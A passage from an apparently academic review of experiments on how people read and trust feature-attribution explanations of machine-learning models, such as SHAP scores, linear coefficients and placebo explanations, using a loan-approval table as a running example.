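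These results are compatible if people dislike unnecessary causes more than they dislike long explanations. A second disease is unnecessary when one disease accounts for both symptoms, but income is needed in the loan table because the three larger scores can't explain the approval on their own. A reader might find a three-row explanation unsatisfying because she can see that it doesn't lead to the outcome. If readers want enough causes to account for a decision, designers have a reason to care about sufficiency, however limited readers' attention is.

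### How to tell the reasons apart

People can end up using only a few cues because they want to save effort, because some cues are prominent, or because they are looking for causes. Counting the cues they use won't distinguish these reasons, but changing the display or the question might. Suppose the lender sorts the loan table alphabetically and prints the savings row in red. An applicant who wants to save effort will read from the top, starting with age of newest account, debt ratio and income. One who reacts to prominence will start with savings, and one who wants to know why she was approved will look for minus signs. None of these applicants would start with missed payments, although it has the largest score. When the table is sorted by importance, someone who reads only the top rows may be looking for the most important features or may be stopping early to save effort.

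Raising the stakes should also show whether people are satisficing or using take-the-best. If they satisfice, skipping rows to save effort, they should read more when a mistake would be more serious, because they can demand a better answer before stopping. Take-the-best, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein define it, wouldn't lead them to read more, because a person using it stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, whatever is at stake.

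Higher stakes may not help people who are distracted by a prominent cue, because they may not know that anything is wrong. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes experiments in which people predicted the results of basketball games from performance statistics, with or without the names of the teams. Knowing the names made their predictions less accurate. In one experiment, fans bet real money. Those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped, so the money gave them no reason to ignore them. Team names may have distracted them from the statistics because the names are familiar and easy to have opinions about.

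Reading more may not correct the influence of prominence either. Taylor and Fiske's observers heard the whole conversation and still gave too much credit to the person they were facing. Similarly, an applicant with a lot to lose might read all ten rows of the alphabetical table and still think that her savings, in red, had mattered most. Sorting the table by importance or removing the red ink would probably help her more than a warning to read carefully. Neither change is enough for the applicant who asks why she was approved, because she needs an explanation that compares approval with rejection.

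## What readers of feature explanations attend to

Premise 2, that readers of a feature attribution use only its top few features, needs testing on people who are reading an explanation. In the most detailed test so far, many readers started with the largest scores but moved on to smaller ones when the largest left them undecided. Other readers ignored the scores.

### Predicting a model's output from five features

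In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied readers through forward simulation, a task in which a person sees a case and predicts the model's output. The cases were wines, patches of forest, and adults whose income the model had to classify. Each case had five features, and the model put it into one of two classes, labelled on screen as type 1 and type 2 for the wines.

Some participants saw only the feature values. Others also saw scores from LIME or SHAP, drawn as bars without numbers. Signed bars showed how strongly each feature pushed the model and towards which class. Unsigned bars showed only strength, and features that pushed against the model's output got no bar. For the approved loan applicant, an unsigned display would have bars for income and savings but none for missed payments.

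The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while they worked through 20 cases each. For each case the students predicted the output from the values alone, then predicted it again with the scores if they were in a session that had them, and then learned the model's answer. Their remarks pointed to four strategies:

- Some settled on a fixed subset of features that seemed to matter in general. One student attended to a wine's "vinegar taint" and said, "I'm ignoring the rest."
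- Some picked out the features with the largest scores in the case at hand, and recalled earlier cases with similar values for those features.
- Some added up the scores on each side and chose the class with the larger total.
- A few looked for patterns in the scores themselves, such as vinegar taint scoring higher than alcohol, and paid no attention to the values.

Students who saw no scores used a fixed subset of the features, even though there were only five. Those who saw unsigned scores varied, and one stopped using the scores because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

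All the students who saw signed scores ended up adding them. They often looked only at the longest bars, but when the two sides nearly cancelled out, they considered the shorter ones too. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a reader can see at a glance whether the remaining bars are long enough to change the answer. The screen always listed a wine's features in the same order, so these students were responding to the bars' length, not their position. Premise 2 describes what they did in easy cases but fails in close ones, where a mistake about a small score could change the answer.

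### The strategies as formulas

To look for the same strategies in a larger group, Bin Rawshan and colleagues wrote each one as a model of a reader's memory and arithmetic. A reader who matches cases on the most important features compares the current case $x$ with a remembered case $x'$ only on $\mathcal{F}_k$, the set of top-k features. The distance between the two cases is

$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{F}_k}(x_r-x'_r)^2,$$

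and their similarity is

$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha d(x,x')+A},\qquad A=-0.5\ln(\Delta t).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the reader saw the remembered case. A case she saw four times as long ago counts half as much, and she forgets cases after a certain time. The probability that she answers "type 1" is the total similarity of the type 1 cases she remembers, divided by that of all the cases she remembers. If $k$ is 2 and alcohol and sulphates have the largest scores, she treats two wines that match on those features as identical, however much their acidity differs.

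A reader who adds up scores answers "type 1" with probability

$$P(\text{type 1})=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r y_r\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $a_r$ is the size of a feature's score and $y_r$ is +1 if the feature points to type 1 and −1 if it points to type 2. The number $\zeta$ sets how strongly the total affects her answer. Signed bars give her each $y_r$, whereas with unsigned bars she has to work out the directions from earlier cases.

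Suppose the five signed scores are +0.50, −0.30, −0.30, +0.10 and +0.05, and $\zeta$ is 2.8, about the average the researchers found. A reader who uses only the largest score has an 80% chance of answering "type 1". If she uses the top three, the chance is 43%. If she uses all five, it is 53%, so including the two smallest scores changes which answer is more likely.

### How often readers used each strategy

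The larger study had 335 online participants, not counting 165 people who failed questions that checked whether they could read the display. The results therefore describe readers who had shown some understanding of it. Each participant saw one kind of display, practised on 10 cases and then, without feedback, predicted 18 cases with the explanation and 18 without it. They did all this twice. These are the percentages of correct predictions when the explanations were visible:

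| Cases | No scores | Unsigned scores | Signed scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult income | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Forest cover | 58% | 62% | 95% |
| Wine quality | 61% | 65% | 84% |

Readers of signed scores did best with all three kinds of case, though for income their lead over readers of unsigned scores could be due to chance. Readers of unsigned scores did reliably better than readers without scores only for income.

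Readers who see signed scores can answer accurately without understanding the model. SHAP scores are additive, so readers can often work out the answer by adding up the bars, even if they don't know why a feature matters. In the forest cases, which used SHAP, accuracy fell from 95% to 57% when the researchers removed the scores. People who had never seen any scores were right 58% of the time.

The researchers then fitted the strategies to each participant's answers and chose the best match, penalizing complexity. The next table gives the results for readers who saw unsigned scores. The ranges cover the three kinds of case, and the last column ranks the strategies by accuracy.

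| Strategy | Share of sessions | Accuracy rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding up scores | 37–39% | 1 |
| Matching on the case's most important features | 18–37% | 2 |
| Matching on score patterns | 3–7% | 3 |
| Using a fixed subset of features | 22–35% | 4 |

This ranking held less well for wine, and many of the differences in accuracy were too small to rule out chance. Random guessing was the best match for 14.2% of all participants. When the signed scores were shown, every participant who wasn't guessing matched the adding strategy. When the scores were hidden, only 32–65% still estimated and added them, and the others used a fixed subset.

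The readers who used a fixed subset of features are a problem for premise 2. They judged from a few features, as the premise predicts, but they chose those features based on earlier cases and ignored the scores. More accurate or stable top-three scores would not have helped these readers unless something first persuaded them to look at the scores.

These shares are less certain than the table suggests, because each match is based on 18 answers and two strategies often lead to the same answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that their strategy models predicted people's answers better than standard machine-learning methods did, which is true of the raw fit. But for readers of signed scores, a small neural network did better on the measure that penalises complexity, scoring 21.3 against 25.7 for the strategy models (lower is better). The students' own remarks are therefore important evidence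 that these readers add up the bars.

### How many features they used

The best-fitting number of features averaged 2.3 for readers who matched cases on the most important features, 2.9 for those who used a fixed subset, and 3.8 for those who added up scores. The researchers allowed only values from 1 to 4, so these averages are weaker evidence than they seem that people use only a few features. Someone who used all five would have been recorded as using four, and the average for those who added up scores is close to that limit. Some of the published standard deviations are also larger than a range of 1 to 4 permits, so there is an error in either the range or the deviations.

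Bin Rawshan and colleagues also generated artificial readers from the fitted values and checked whether those who used more features were more accurate. They found no consistent trend. With only five features available, using four instead of two may make little difference to accuracy, and the result can't show what would happen with ten or fifty.

They tested other numbers of features only in simulation. They created 100 artificial readers for each condition and gave them wine and forest cases with one to nine features. Without scores, the artificial readers became less accurate as the number of features grew. With unsigned scores, their accuracy fell less, and with signed scores it rose.

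The researchers offer these results as hypotheses for later studies. The artificial readers kept habits fitted to people who saw five features, and they could not get bored or switch strategy when the list grew. Premise 2 is partly that people change how they read when there is too much to take in, so a simulation that rules out such a change can't test it. Testing it requires experiments in which real people see different numbers of features.

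### Where readers look

Readers' answers don't show whether they saw the rows they didn't use. Eye-tracking can help, because it records fixations, the moments when gaze rests on one spot. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency over 16 sessions. The analysts look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. For each offence, a model listed the 20 crimes most likely to be linked to it, and coloured cells showed how much each of five features contributed to a crime's score: similarity of method, distance between the locations, time between the crimes, difference in time of day, and difference in the victims' ages.

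All five features drew some fixations, but distance and similarity of method drew the most. Analysts kept looking at those two columns even near the bottom of the list, where they had stopped checking the overall scores. According to Woodhams and colleagues, these two features contributed most to the model's scores, which fits premise 2. But the analysts also knew these features best from their own work, so familiarity could explain the pattern too.

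The analysts fixated most often on each crime's reference number, which they needed to look up the crime in another database. The number did not indicate whether two crimes were linked. In 12 of the 16 sessions, the analysts also opened, at least ten times, a separate table of what the offender had done in each crime. The table did not come from the model and could have more than a hundred columns. Their willingness to accept a link therefore probably depended on much more than the top two features, or even all five.

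An explanation can also change where people look without changing what they do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff wore eye-tracking glasses, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, which each participant could accept or decline. In one version, every suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The experiment measured both gaze and decisions, though the reasons were not feature scores.

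With the reasons on screen, participants spent a median of 23.7% of their viewing time on the suggestions, up from 18.8% without them, and a median of 63.5% on the shift plan, down from 71.2%. But they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed. They must have spent some of the extra viewing time reading the added text. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a small effect on decisions.

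Eye-trackers have trouble distinguishing closely spaced rows, such as those in a table of scores. Meza Martínez (2023), in *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, tested explanations of loan decisions on 22 people and analysed the recordings of 19, all but one of them students. To tell which part of a chart a person was looking at, he spread the parts out and cut the LIME and SHAP charts from seven features to six. Readers may find it easier to take in every row of these charts than of the more crowded ones used in practice. He and four colleagues also turned this work into a journal article, which the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced in *New Publication in ACM TiiS* (2023).

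If an applicant never looks at the savings row, she almost certainly didn't use its score. But if she does look at it, she may be using the score, struggling to understand it or searching for another row. To find out, researchers could change the score and see whether her judgement changes. Ideally they would also track her eyes, to distinguish rows she missed from rows she read and dismissed.

### When longer words look more important

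Even a reader who looks at every score may misjudge which is largest. Explanations of text often colour each word by its score, so the strongest colour should mark the most important word. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed online workers coloured texts in English and German and asked them to rate how important each word had been to a model. They tested what besides colour affected the ratings by fitting a regression that allowed for curved relationships and differences between people.

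Word length influenced how important readers thought a word was, although it had nothing to do with the scores. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a follow-up by Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, explains that people may rate longer words as more important, and that how common a word is also affects their ratings. Its experiment found that the colouring of the words next to a word changes how important it seems, and that the left and right neighbours have different effects.

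These results separate importance from prominence more directly than the study of job counsellors did, because the participants' only task was to report the importance that the colours showed. Even if a method picked the right three words and kept them stable, a reader might still think a different three were the most important. This is probably less of a problem in the loan table, which prints its scores as numbers. If a designer coloured the feature names instead, "recent credit inquiries" might look more important than "savings" partly because it is longer.

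Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they estimated how much people overrated or underrated each word's importance and adjusted its colour to compensate. In the other, they replaced the colours with bar charts. Each remedy reduced the effect of some distorting factors. Some failures to use the top features may therefore come from the display rather than from a limit on how many features a reader can handle.

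### Asking for fewer features, and for more

Some readers would like explanations to list fewer features. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews held in 2019 with 32 people who had no technical training in AI. Participants saw cards with mock-ups of 12 kinds of explanation for tasks such as estimating a house price or a person's risk of diabetes. They chose the feature attribution card in 143 of 248 cases, and all of them understood it easily. A few suggested hiding features with scores below a cut-off that the user could set, and one said this would "reduce the cognitive load".

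Some participants also planned to act on the largest scores alone. One saw that body weight scored higher than exercise and said she would change her diet instead of going to the gym every day. Another would have focused on blood sugar and ignored calories, which scored lower, although Jin and colleagues point out that the two affect each other. These remarks are good evidence for premise 2 when people want to know what to change, though the risks were invented and the participants had nothing to lose.

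Before his eye-tracking experiment, Meza Martínez tested earlier versions of his charts online, showing 117 people a LIME or SHAP chart of the five most important features. Several of them wanted to see every feature that had influenced the decision, so he raised the number to seven for the next test. Only a few people in either study commented on the length of the list, and those who asked for more features might not have used them. But the requests show that some readers don't regard the lower rows as clutter.

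Letting each reader set the cut-off would satisfy both groups, but readers would have to choose it before knowing what it hides. In the loan table, a cut-off of 6 points would hide income, which was the reason for the approval. Adding a line with the total of the seven hidden rows, −4 points, would at least show the applicant that something below the cut-off had counted in her favour.

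## What happens when more features are shown

Hiding the lower rows of the loan table gives the applicant less to read, but whether that helps depends on how the explanation will be used. The applicant may want to predict the model's output for someone else. A loan officer has to decide how closely to follow the model and notice when its estimate is badly wrong. Both may also care whether the explanation feels clear and convincing. Experiments that vary how much an explanation contains have found different effects on each of these outcomes.

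### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. The researchers preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

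In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two features or eight and had either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth group had no model. Everyone could see the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The two-feature model used only bathrooms and floor area:

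$$\text{price}=350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added six more coefficients. The two models' predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for every apartment but one, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the model looked.

After ten practice rounds, participants saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. On the ten ordinary apartments, people who saw two coefficients were best at guessing the model's output. People who saw eight were the worst of the four groups, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. This may be partly because guessing the larger model's output takes eight multiplications instead of two.

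Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to follow it. Estimates from people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were no closer to its predictions than estimates from people who had the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions. Those who saw the two coefficients also said they were more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but there was no reliable difference in confidence in the second experiment.

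### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented one of them, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at

$$3\times350{,}000+726\times1{,}000-260{,}000=1{,}516{,}000 \text{ dollars}.$$

The model would predict $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. It adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms because it doesn't account for the number of bedrooms. The eight-feature model makes nearly the same mistake, and both predictions round to $1.5 million. The apartment is invented, so it has no true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one.

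People who could see the model's coefficients could have traced the high price to the bathrooms, but their estimates stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million than those of people who couldn't see the coefficients. Whether the model used two features or eight made no reliable difference. The researchers then changed the set-up three times. The last column of the table covers apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

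| Experiment | People | Set-up | Did people correct the model less when they saw its coefficients? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, near the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before meeting the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature models only; half the people got a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning; no reliable difference with it |

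The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. In the first two experiments, seeing the coefficients did not reliably change how far people moved from the model's prediction for this apartment, but it did make their price estimates less accurate. The researchers suggest that the layout may not have been unusual enough to produce the stronger effect.

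In the third experiment, people's reliance on the predictions, measured by weight of advice, was about the same whether the model had two visible coefficients or eight hidden ones. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no difference either.

### Was it overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients gave people so much to take in that they missed the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's output while they estimated the price. People who saw two coefficients guessed the output accurately, so the number in front of them was far too high a price. People who couldn't see the coefficients underestimated the output, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout. In the third experiment,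 people saw their own earlier price estimate instead, and the harm from visible coefficients disappeared.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants were also told in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's price than the others did. Among them, seeing the coefficients made no difference for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment, those who saw the coefficients still stayed closer to the model's price, but the difference could have been due to chance.

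This is only indirect evidence of overload, because the experiment didn't measure attention or mental effort. The warning told people which two facts to compare and hinted that the model might be wrong, which would help anyone who had missed the problem, whatever the reason. For example, someone who saw three bathrooms at $350,000 each might have accepted the price because the sum seemed to justify it. The researchers had noted beforehand that people might follow a model more once they understood how it reached its predictions.

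Overload would also be surprising with such a small display. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the visible formula had two coefficients and a constant, fewer than the four or so chunks that working memory can hold. Distraction seems more likely to me than overload.

The coefficients drew attention to bathrooms and floor area, but the mistake showed in the number of bedrooms, which this model didn't use. A shorter list would not solve that problem. In the loan case, even three accurate scores could draw an officer's attention away from something the model doesn't use, such as a hospital stay that explains all the missed payments.

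The eight-feature model provides better evidence of overload. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices. But this comparison was again made afterwards, and the model's negative coefficient for the total number of rooms may have put people off. The coefficient was negative to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, but participants could have taken it for an error.

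### Counting the work of reading

The number of features is only one source of difficulty. In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues found that people took longer to understand rule-based explanations when they were more complex. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage and colleagues, 2019) compares kinds of complexity, including longer rules, newly defined concepts and repeated terms. New concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did, across different tasks and subjects.

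Suppose the lender defines "stretched budget" as a high debt ratio combined with short employment. Using the phrase makes a rule shorter, but the applicant has to learn what it means before she can apply the rule. Combining features therefore helps most when readers already know the combination, as a loan officer knows what a "thin file" is.

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the effort of reading a chart. Their method combines two ways of describing a whole model. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how the prediction changes with that feature. A sparse linear model leaves out the weaker features and shows each remaining one as a single bar. COGAM uses curves where they add accuracy and bars elsewhere.

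It measures effort in visual chunks. Readers tend to take in a rising or falling trend as a unit, so each stretch of a curve between turning points counts as one chunk. If a display has $C$ stretches of curve, $L$ straight-line graphs and $B$ bars, its load is proportional to

$$C+\alpha L+\beta B.$$

To find the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the researchers timed 305 people studying charts with 4, 8 or 12 features. Leaving out the terms for age, recall and the starting level, the fitted reading time $t$ was

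$$\log t = 0.039\,C+0.071\,L+0.048\,B.$$

If these are natural logarithms, each extra bar adds about 5% to the reading time, and going from 4 bars to 12 adds about 47%. The equation assumes a steady rise, so it can't show a sudden limit at four or seven features. The published weight for a bar, 0.686, doesn't follow from the equation either. Dividing 0.048 by 0.039 gives 1.23 instead, so COGAM may underestimate the effort of reading bars compared with curves.

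The timings apply best to people who have to remember an explanation. Abdul and colleagues told participants to memorise the chart because it would disappear, whereas a loan applicant can keep her table. They also accepted only people who passed a chart-reading test, and more than 1,000 of the 1,318 who attempted the study didn't get through the screening.

The researchers then compared load with accuracy on four datasets covering house prices in Boston and Ames, concrete strength, and wine quality. More accurate explanations usually had more chunks, but not always. For two datasets, a mixture of curves and bars was about as accurate as the full set of curves and about as easy to read as the bars. For Ames, bars alone were slightly more accurate than the full set of curves.

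In a further study with 398 people, the researchers compared one COGAM explanation with bars alone and with the full set of curves. *Human-centred explainable AI*, an article from NUS Computing at the researchers' own university, says COGAM succeeded in reducing cognitive load. However, the researchers had chosen a case in which the mixture offered an especially good trade-off, so designers should not usually expect the same result, even though it is possible.

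### Three weights or six

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) varied both the length and the format of explanations. Their 340 participants learned how a model classified wines or mushrooms. Some saw weights, and had to multiply them by the feature values and add up the results. Others saw a decision tree, a series of questions about whether a feature is above a threshold, in which each answer determines the next question. A third group saw a mixture of the two. The simpler explanations had three weights or up to two questions in a row, and the more complex ones had six weights or up to three questions.

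Complexity had no significant effect, either on predicting the model's output or on changing one feature so that the output changed. Format did matter, in ways that depended on the data:

- For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly with rules and 65.6% with weights.
- For wines, people working from memory were right 72.3% of the time if they had learned weights and 63.9% if they had learned rules.
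- When people had to change a wine's classification, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules.

People also applied the rules less accurately from memory than when they could see them. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines, while hiding the weights made no reliable difference.

Readers may have coped with six weights by ignoring some of them. In an earlier round of interviews with 24 students, some concentrated on the features with the largest effects, and one "mainly looked at" a mushroom's height and width. This supports premise 2, that readers use only the top few features, but also means that a longer list won't necessarily harm them. Readers of a tree have to make only one comparison at a time, however many questions it contains.

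The study could still have missed a moderate effect of length because each of its twelve combinations of format, complexity and data had only about 28 participants. Its longest explanation had six weights, so it can't show what would happen with fifty.

### When explanations made learners worse

An explanation can also leave people worse off than having none. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* by teaching people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The game had nine territories on three islands, and a player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

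A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers put these rules into words and pictures. To win in two moves, for example, a player should leave herself with two threats to complete a set and her opponent with none. The rule for winning in three moves includes this one as a step. All participants practised on examples and learned the right answers, but only some also saw the explanations.

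The main comparison used 58 online participants with middling initial scores, 29 who saw explanations and 29 who didn't. After training, those who saw explanations were better at two-move wins than those who didn't. They were no better at one-move wins, and their scores on three-move wins fell.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule must be simple enough to learn, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. A rule for one-move wins saves no effort, because a player can just look for the winning move. The researchers argue that the three-move rule is too complex to learn.

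They measure difficulty by treating learning as a search through all the rules a person might consider. Under their assumptions, each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Four clauses allow $32^4$, or about a million rules, while the seven clauses of the three-move rule allow $32^7$, or about 34 billion. They put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students.

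Those limits are weakly supported. The researchers estimated them from how much of the strategy participants could describe afterwards, so the same experiment supplied both the limits and the evidence for them. A person given a rule also doesn't need to search for it among billions of others. The hardest problem also had the longest rule, so separating the effects of length and difficulty would require comparing a long and a short explanation of the same three-move win.

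The harm also needs confirmation. The student comparison had only nine people, two of whom received no explanations, and showed no significant effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect either. The experiment gives some reason to worry that a complicated explanation can confuse learners, but it doesn't establish how complicated an explanation has to be to do so.

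### When more explanation helped

In *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) found that extra information helped people spot errors. They asked 30 data-science practitioners to check a model that predicted acute kidney injury in patients hospitalised with COVID-19. Each participant judged whether the model was right about 12 patients. The model was wrong about half of them.

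For each patient, participants first saw a feature attribution. They then also saw a curve showing how the prediction would change as the most important feature varied. Finally, they saw a second feature attribution, based on Shapley values, and another curve. Between the first and last screens, correct judgements rose from 52% to 66%, and the share of answers participants marked as definite rose from 23% to 35%.

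The extra charts may not account for the whole improvement. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so people may have improved partly because they had longer to think about each patient. No separate group looked at the first chart three times for comparison. Baniecki and colleagues also chose patients on whom three experts had largely agreed after seeing all the charts, which probably favoured the fuller display. Even so, accuracy fell for one patient after the second screen and for another after the third.

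The practitioners had mixed feelings about the longer display. Of the 19 who commented on its advantages, 18 mentioned the additional information, while 15 of the 21 who commented on its drawbacks mentioned the mental effort. Readers can apparently prefer to have an explanation even if they find it tiring. Baniecki and colleagues also cite experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues (2020), in which people did not find longer rules less plausible than shorter ones.

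### Matching the length to the task

The two groups' different tasks may explain why the practitioners' results seem to conflict with those for the three-bathroom apartment. The practitioners knew they were looking for wrong predictions, and they could use the extra charts to check one view of the model against another. The people pricing apartments were not looking for errors, and the coefficients showed them how the model calculated a price but not what it had left out. Expertise may also matter, since the practitioners worked with data and the people pricing apartments were ordinary online participants.

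Studies differ on whether showing more features helps readers predict the model's output, mainly because they use different formats. Eight coefficients require eight multiplications, whereas signed bars already show each feature's contribution. CoAX found that simulated readers of such bars became more accurate as features were added. An applicant who wants to see how the loan model reached 47% is probably better off with all ten signed scores and their total than with only three scores, from which she would calculate 51%.

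Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases and asking them for their own estimate before they see the model's. When an officer is checking for mistakes, either step could help her notice an applicant the model handles badly, whether the table has three rows or ten.

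## How explanations change trust, and whether readers notice wrong ones

Suppose a loan officer sees the 47% in the table and decides to trust the model. According to premise 3, the top few scores produced her trust. But she might also trust the model because the lender supplied an explanation, or because the scores agree with what she already believed about borrowers. Researchers can separate these causes by varying one at a time. If people trust the model as much with meaningless scores as with real ones, the content of the scores can't be the cause.

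### What experiments on trust measure

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025 on how a system's design affects trust in it. Self-report was the only measure in 24 of them (73%), while two measured only behaviour and five combined behaviour with self-report. An earlier review of work from 2011 to 2021 found almost the same dependence on self-report, in 70% of studies. The 2026 review's search terms included "trust scale" and "trust questionnaire", which may have tilted its sample towards studies that use them, but there is still much more evidence about the trust people report than about how they behave.

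Twenty of the 33 studies were about explanations, and their results conflict. In some, explanations raised trust, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. In others, they slowed people down or increased mental effort without improving trust.

An experiment that compares people who get an explanation with people who get none can't settle premise 3. It changes two things at once, because the people who see the features also know that the system gave an explanation. Researchers need a third group that gets an explanation containing no information.

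### Explanations with nothing in them

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When the researcher had twenty pages, the empty reason no longer helped.

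In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested how uninformative explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Their 30 participants planned meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Another ten saw real ones, which described how the algorithm calculated calories and how certain it was. The last ten saw placebos, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

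| Explanation | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Strongly agreed | Chose the salad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo seems to have raised both stated trust and reliance. Real explanations may have had a further effect, since twice as many people agreed strongly, but groups of ten are too small to tell, and Eiband and colleagues did no statistical tests.

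Another problem is that the placebo contained a promise. It told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the uninformative "because". The four who chose it in the group with real explanations said they did so because the system was so certain. None of these eight people gave the algorithm's reasoning as their reason for following it.

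The stakes were low too, and all the participants had a background in IT. Langer's result for twenty pages gives some reason to expect that an empty explanation would be less likely to satisfy a loan officer than someone choosing a hypothetical lunch. But the experiment by Eiband and colleagues shows how easily a questionnaire can mislead. If they had compared only real explanations with none, they would have seen trust rise from 2 people in 10 to 10 in 10 and could have attributed the rise to the information in the explanations.

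### Random scores as a control

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used randomly drawn feature scores as a placebo. Their 796 online participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and had to choose which would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both had to price New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice.

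Everyone saw bar charts in the same style. Depending on the group, the bars showed SHAP scores, random numbers, or the weights of a linear model fitted by one of two methods, ridge and lasso. Both methods keep the weights small, and lasso also sets some of them to zero. Half the participants saw models that used 19 numerical features, and the other half saw models with eight more features, most of them yes-or-no indicators. These are the percentages of right choices:

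| Scores in the chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People who saw random scores, which contain no information about the models, still chose correctly 60.2% of the time (second column). Dinu and colleagues suspect that, despite a warning in the instructions, these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error. Doing so gives the right answer in six of the ten examples with 27 features and five of the ten with 19.

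SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points better than a coin toss, but just 9 points better than the random-score control. With 19 features, SHAP's gain over random scores is only 3 points. People did worse with ridge weights for the larger models than with random scores.

Dinu and colleagues showed each participant charts of different lengths, from one feature to 19, and found no evidence that the length mattered. They measured how well people picked the better model but didn't measure trust, so their results can't show what makes people trust a model. The results do suggest that people who based their trust on real feature scores would often trust the wrong model, because in most groups the scores barely helped people tell a good model from a bad one.

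### Misreading by data scientists

Even trained data scientists have trouble with these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two tools, the SHAP software package and a program that fits generalised additive models. The researchers held six pilot interviews to find out what commonly goes wrong in data scientists' work. They then watched eleven data scientists try to use the tools to find such problems, and surveyed 197 data scientists.

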